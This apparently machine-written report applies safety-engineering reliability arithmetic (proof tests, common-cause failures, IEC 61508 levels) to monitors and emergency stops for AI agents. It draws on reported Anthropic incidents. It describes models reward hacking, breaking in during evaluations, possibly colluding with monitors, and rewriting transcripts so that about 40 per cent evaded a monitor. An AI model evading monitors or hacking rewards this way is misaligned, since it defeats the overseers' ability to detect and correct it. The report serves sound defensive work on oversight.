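A monitor that reads 80 per cent of all runs and catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones it reads catches 72 per cent of harmful runs overall. With the same staff and actuator, the chance of a timely stop is 58 per cent, down from 72 per cent when the monitor reads every run.

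Anthropic's April report disclosed that its offline monitoring, which reviews runs afterwards, did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations. The break-ins that the company disclosed in July happened during evaluations, and it found them only when it searched about 141,000 old transcripts in which Claude could have reached the internet. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that events at OpenAI prompted that search, and doubts Anthropic's assurance that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. The objection is strong for the runs that nobody was monitoring, but it applies less to how well the monitor performed on the runs it did read.

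ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a remaining gap. The monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, and Anthropic couldn't confirm part of its account of one incident because it had no monitoring record. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

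The refund company can check what its current monitor covers by comparing the payments in the monitor's log with those on the bank's statement. Any payment that appears only on the statement went out by a route the monitor doesn't cover.

### How often a switch may fail

Engineers who design safeguards for machinery and process plants start from the harm an operator can tolerate. Suppose an agent tries to delete the refund company's customer table about once every two years, and the company can tolerate losing it once in 50 years. The switch must then fail in no more than 4 per cent of attempts. The chain in the example fails in 28 per cent of cases, so the company would lose the table about once every seven years.

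IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safeguards, defines four safety integrity levels. For a safeguard that has to act no more than once a year, the level depends on its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when needed.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Average time between losses, with one attempt every two years |
|---|---|---|
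| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 20 to 200 years |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 200 to 2,000 years |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2,000 to 20,000 years |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 20,000 to 200,000 years |

The company's 4 per cent target is in level 1, the least demanding, and the example chain falls far short of even that level. A level applies to the complete safeguard, from the sensor to the part that acts, so a switch with a mediocre monitor can't reach a high level even if its actuator is excellent.

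For safeguards in frequent use, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour. A refund cap that has to block ten payments a month belongs in this group. Its faults also show up sooner, because bad payments appear in the accounts. An emergency stop is harder to judge because it may not be needed for years.

### Proof tests

A fault in an emergency stop can stay hidden until someone presses the button. For example, somebody might move the service that cancels keys to a new address and forget to update the stop button. A proof test finds such faults by operating the switch in full.

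The standard calculation assumes that hidden faults occur at a constant rate λ, that the operator tests the switch every T hours, and that it repairs any fault at once. The chance that the switch is broken *t* hours after a test is about λ*t*. This rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so its average is

λT / 2.

Suppose the actuator develops one hidden fault per 100,000 hours, or about one in eleven years.

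| Interval between tests | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| A year (8,760 hours) | 0.044 |
| A month (730 hours) | 0.0037 |
| A week (168 hours) | 0.00084 |

The actuator alone uses up the company's whole allowance of 4 per cent if it is tested yearly. Monthly tests cut its share to less than a tenth of that, which leaves the rest for the monitor and the staff.

The test has to be complete. Suppose the monthly test sends the stop command and sees the agent halt, but doesn't check whether the agent's key still works. If this leaves a tenth of the possible faults undetected until a full inspection every five years, the average rises to

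0.9 × 0.0037 + 0.1 × 0.00001 × 43,800 / 2 = 0.025,

which is about seven times worse. A test payment with the cancelled key, which the bank should refuse, would close most of that gap. The test itself costs little. A five-minute stop delays about a dozen refund requests, or fewer at night.

### Two switches that fail together

A second switch improves reliability less if both switches can fail from the same cause. If two actuators have the same fault rate λ, independent faults and a monthly test interval T, the chance that both are broken when needed averages (λT)²/3, or about 1 in 56,000. (The divisor is three because both are most likely to be broken late in the interval.) The chance is higher if both depend on the same login or network, or can take the same faulty software update.

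Engineers often call the share of hidden faults that disable both switches the "beta factor", β. These shared faults add βλT/2 to the average probability that both switches fail when needed.

| Share of faults that disable both | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 56,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 19,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 2,600 |
| All | 1 in 270 |

If one fault in ten disables both switches, the pair is about twenty times less reliable than the simple calculation implies, and if every fault does, the second switch adds no reliability.

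Anthropic had a failure of this kind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a single setting turned off both the blocking and the logging on platforms where contractors rate its models, so the log could not show that the filter was off. It stayed that way for eleven months. Anthropic's February risk report had not considered these platforms, and the company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". A monthly proof test that sent one forbidden request through the contractors' platform would probably have found the fault within weeks.

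The refund company can look for shared causes of failure in a copy of its system. It can disable the staff login, then the office network, then the main cloud account, and check each time whether at least one way of stopping the agent still works. If the stop button and its backup both require the staff login, both will fail in the first test.

Monitors can also share faults with the agents they watch. Anthropic uses one Claude model to monitor another, and models with similar training may overlook the same things or even cooperate. Its staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts, many chosen without relying on the monitor's scores, and found few important misses. They also gave models small opportunities to overlook another copy's bad behaviour and saw nothing worrying, but the scenarios were not very realistic and another model did most of the grading. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio,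 Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists how to verify oversight delegated to AI systems among its research priorities.

### Where the arithmetic stops working

The company could ignore fault rates and count successful stops. By the rule of three, it would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that the chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000. A single failure would raise the number to about 4,700. At one test a month, 3,000 tests would take 250 years, but a program that stops a test agent every five minutes could finish in about ten days.

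The company may learn little more from 3,000 repetitions of the same test than from one. The λT/2 formula describes faults that occur at random, such as a corroded relay. Software doesn't wear out. Its programming mistakes are present from the time it is written, and they cause a failure whenever the right conditions occur. A stop command may work every time on a quiet server and still fail whenever a thousand agents flood the network. IEC 61508 treats the two kinds of fault differently, and addresses design mistakes through requirements on how engineers develop and check the software.

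An emergency also tends to create the unusual conditions in which software fails. When OpenAI's agents overloaded a shared service in July, any stop command that depended on that service would have failed when staff needed it. Multiplying the chance of an emergency by the average chance of a broken switch would have underestimated the risk of both happening together.

Monitors show the same pattern. Axios reports that of 40 simulated attacks on Anthropic's monitoring, 20 escaped in all ten trials and only 8 were caught every time. If misses were random and each trial had an even chance of catching the attack, only about one attack in a thousand would escape all ten trials. The monitor evidently missed some kinds of attack consistently, so running it again on those attacks would add very little.

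This weakens an argument that Anthropic makes for its monitoring, which is that a misaligned model sabotaging its work at random would find it hard to do so exactly once. Suppose the model has *n* opportunities. It is most likely to attack exactly once if it attacks each with probability 1/*n*, and even then the chance is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹, or about 37 per cent for large *n*. More often, it would attack either never or at least twice. A monitor that catches 72 per cent of attacks, and whose misses are independent, would catch at least one of two attacks 92 per cent of the time. But if the monitor can't recognise that kind of attack, its chance of catching one stays near zero however often the model repeats it. Even where the argument works, it covers only harm that the company can repair after the first attack, as Anthropic says.

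A capable agent could also search for the conditions in which a monitor fails. Anthropic tested this on the monitor it uses during training. It had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reward hacking, where a model cheats on a task to earn its reward, to make the cheating harder to detect. With one attempt each, none of the tested hacks fell below the threshold at which Anthropic would treat the problem as severe. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40 per cent fell below it.

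Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard, because it doesn't train its models against this monitor and an agent normally can't see the monitor's reasoning. That is a fair reply for now, but the protection therefore depends partly on secrecy, as Anthropic acknowledges. If a description of the monitor leaked, detection rates measured before the leak could become useless, whereas a relay's failure rate doesn't rise when its wiring diagram is published.

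### Layers, drills and model changes

The engineering methods are still useful. For example, proof tests find a stop button that points to an old address. But the company can't treat a calculated failure rate as a guarantee, and it has to reduce its dependence on any one part.

The best layers don't rely on the monitor's judgement. For the customer table, the company could keep a backup under an account that no agent can reach. If the switch fails in 28 per cent of attempts and the backup fails in 5 per cent, the company loses the data in 1.4 per cent of attempts, or about once in 140 years. That meets its target of 50 years without any improvement to the monitor. The calculation assumes the two failures are unrelated, so it would be wrong if a stolen administrator's account gave access to both.

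Drills should vary whatever could matter in an emergency, such as the load, the time of day and the task the agent is halfway through. In some drills, the organiser should disable the usual way of stopping the agent without telling the staff on duty. As with planted test cases, someone who didn't build the switch should design part of the programme. METR's tester, for example, found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, although none was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

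Outside testers need access to evidence. Anthropic assured Representative Greg Casar that its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour in three of its incidents. Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while it withheld the logs. A customer who relies on a supplier's switch is in a similar position, and could ask in its contract for the number of tests, the test conditions and every failure.

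A change of model requires new tests of the switch as well as a new trial of the rules. Anthropic's February report lists developments that would cast doubt on its conclusions, including wide use of almost any newly fine-tuned model, a large improvement in reasoning, and use in a setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model does. The report exempts updates that use less than 5 per cent of the original fine-tuning computation, if there is good reason to expect no important change in behaviour. The refund company can't see how much computation its supplier used, so it should treat every new version as a change and avoid automatic upgrades.

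Changes to the monitor can also affect its reliability. Anthropic's later monitor did better than the earlier one on synthetic runs but caught one fewer of the seven real ones. Seven cases are too few to show that the monitor got worse, but the result is a reason to rerun the old tests after an upgrade. Anthropic also says it regularly adjusts its second-stage filters without measuring how many real attacks they discard.

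### When a filter can't check something

A switch can work as designed and still let through an action it never checked. Google Cloud says its Model Armor filter doesn't screen some content, including audio, video, encoded text and images inside documents. The filter scans only the first 256 web addresses in a text. It also checks each message separately, so it may miss a fraud that a customer spreads over several harmless-looking messages.

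Google Cloud describes one case in which the image filter reports its own failure. If a program sends an image to a regional service that doesn't support image screening, the reply contains the result "FAILURE". The program that called Model Armor is responsible for blocking, so the outcome depends on how its developers handle that result. If the program checks only for a block verdict, it will let the image through, and the switch will fail open even though nobody chose that setting.

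The company should therefore make its gateway distinguish between "checked and allowed", "checked and blocked" and "not checked". It can test this by sending a file type the filter doesn't support, making the filter respond too slowly, and turning the filter off. In each test somebody should check whether the payment went out, since an error message in the log doesn't prove that the gateway held it.

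The company can estimate the cost of failing closed. A monitor that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. If the gateway holds all refunds during those hours, about 1,200 customers wait. At five dollars per customer, the delays cost about 6,000 dollars a year. The company might accept this for payments but let order lookups continue unchecked, because a lookup can't lose money.

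### Speed, misuse and surviving copies

A stop fails the test if it takes longer than what engineers call the process safety time, the time between a fault and the resulting accident. The refund company's agents handle a request about every 26 seconds. A stop that takes 35 seconds, the maximum OpenAI gives for Control Room, would let one or two more payments through. That is acceptable for refunds of 50 dollars but probably not for payments of 25,000 dollars. As with staff response times, the slowest stops matter most, so some tests should run under heavy load.

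The switch also gives power to whoever controls it. An angry employee could shut down the refund service on its busiest day, and an intruder could disable the switch before attacking. Requiring two people to approve every use would make misuse harder but would also delay legitimate stops. If two authorised people each respond in time on 90 per cent of occasions, independently of each other, a stop that needs both succeeds 81 per cent of the time, while a stop that needs either one succeeds 99 per cent of the time. It makes sense to let one person stop the agent but require two to disable the switch, raise a threshold or restart the agent. To address a different danger, Anthropic similarly requires a second employee to approve access to its models' weights, the files that make up a trained model.

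The company also has to protect the keys to the switch. The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, which they used outside their assigned work. This way in stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. Keys that expire after an hour limit how long someone can misuse them.

People with no access to the switch can misuse an automatic stop. If twenty suspicious requests shut down all refunds, anyone who wants to harm the company can stop refunds by sending twenty such requests. The automatic rule should therefore first stop only the account or session that caused the alarm, and a single customer should never be able to trigger a full stop.

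After a stop, the company needs evidence that no agent is still running. Its own list of agents isn't enough, because a forgotten copy won't be on it. Anthropic's search of old transcripts had this weakness. Anthropic later explained that the search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, which staff noticed only in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Those runs contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

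Records that somebody else keeps are a better check. The cloud host's bill shows which machines are running, the model supplier's records show who is still requesting output, and the bank's records show attempts to pay. If none of them shows any activity, that is good evidence only if the company has waited long enough. If a surviving copy would act once an hour on average, at random times, a three-hour wait has about a 5 per cent chance of missing it. If it would act once a day on average, the company has to wait three days for the same assurance. Either wait could miss a job scheduled for the first of the month, so staff also have to search for scheduled jobs directly.

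### A staged acceptance list

Bengio and colleagues find that the evidence behind practices for managing agents varies considerably in maturity, and IEC 61508 was not written for capable agents. The list below is this report's own synthesis of the evidence and methods above. It applies to each kind of action separately, so a company may be at one stage for payments and another for messages.

| Stage | Evidence due before it begins |
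|---|---|
| Report-only | The log agrees with the bank's records, so no route is missing. The trial has an owner, an end date and a limit on false stops. The company can tolerate the harm that it will let through. |
| Manual live stop | In 30 varied drills, some at night, one person has stopped the agent within the time limit, and the bank has refused a test payment each time. The stop also works without the usual login or network. |
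| Automatic stop of one payment or session | Planted cases from somebody outside the team have led to a timely stop often enough to meet the company's target. False stops are within the limit on a share of live traffic. Payments wait when the monitor fails. |
| Automatic stop of the whole service | About 300 automated tests under varied conditions have passed without a failure. Alarms are accurate enough to justify the cost of a full stop. No single customer can trigger it, and staff have practised working without the agent. |

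A company can complete its manual-stop drills on a copy of the system before launch, so the stop button can be live while the rules are still in report-only mode. For actions that would be intolerable even once, the company skips the report-only stage and collects the remaining evidence on a copy.

Thirty drills without a failure suggest that a switch's chance of failing is below about 10 per cent, the threshold for level 1, and 300 suggest that it is below 1 per cent, but only under conditions like those tested. A supplier that claims level 3 for a switch on a capable agent would need at least 3,000 tests of the complete chain without a failure, and a convincing reason to think that the agent won't find a condition the tests left out. Anthropic has published nothing about its monitors that approaches this standard of evidence.

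When a new model, monitor or permission is introduced, the affected automatic controls should return to an earlier stage until they pass again, while the manual stop stays live. Anthropic took a similar approach in August after its own incidents, when it resumed most reinforcement learning with a new classifier but kept some high-risk environments paused until someone had reviewed them by hand or an updated classifier was ready.
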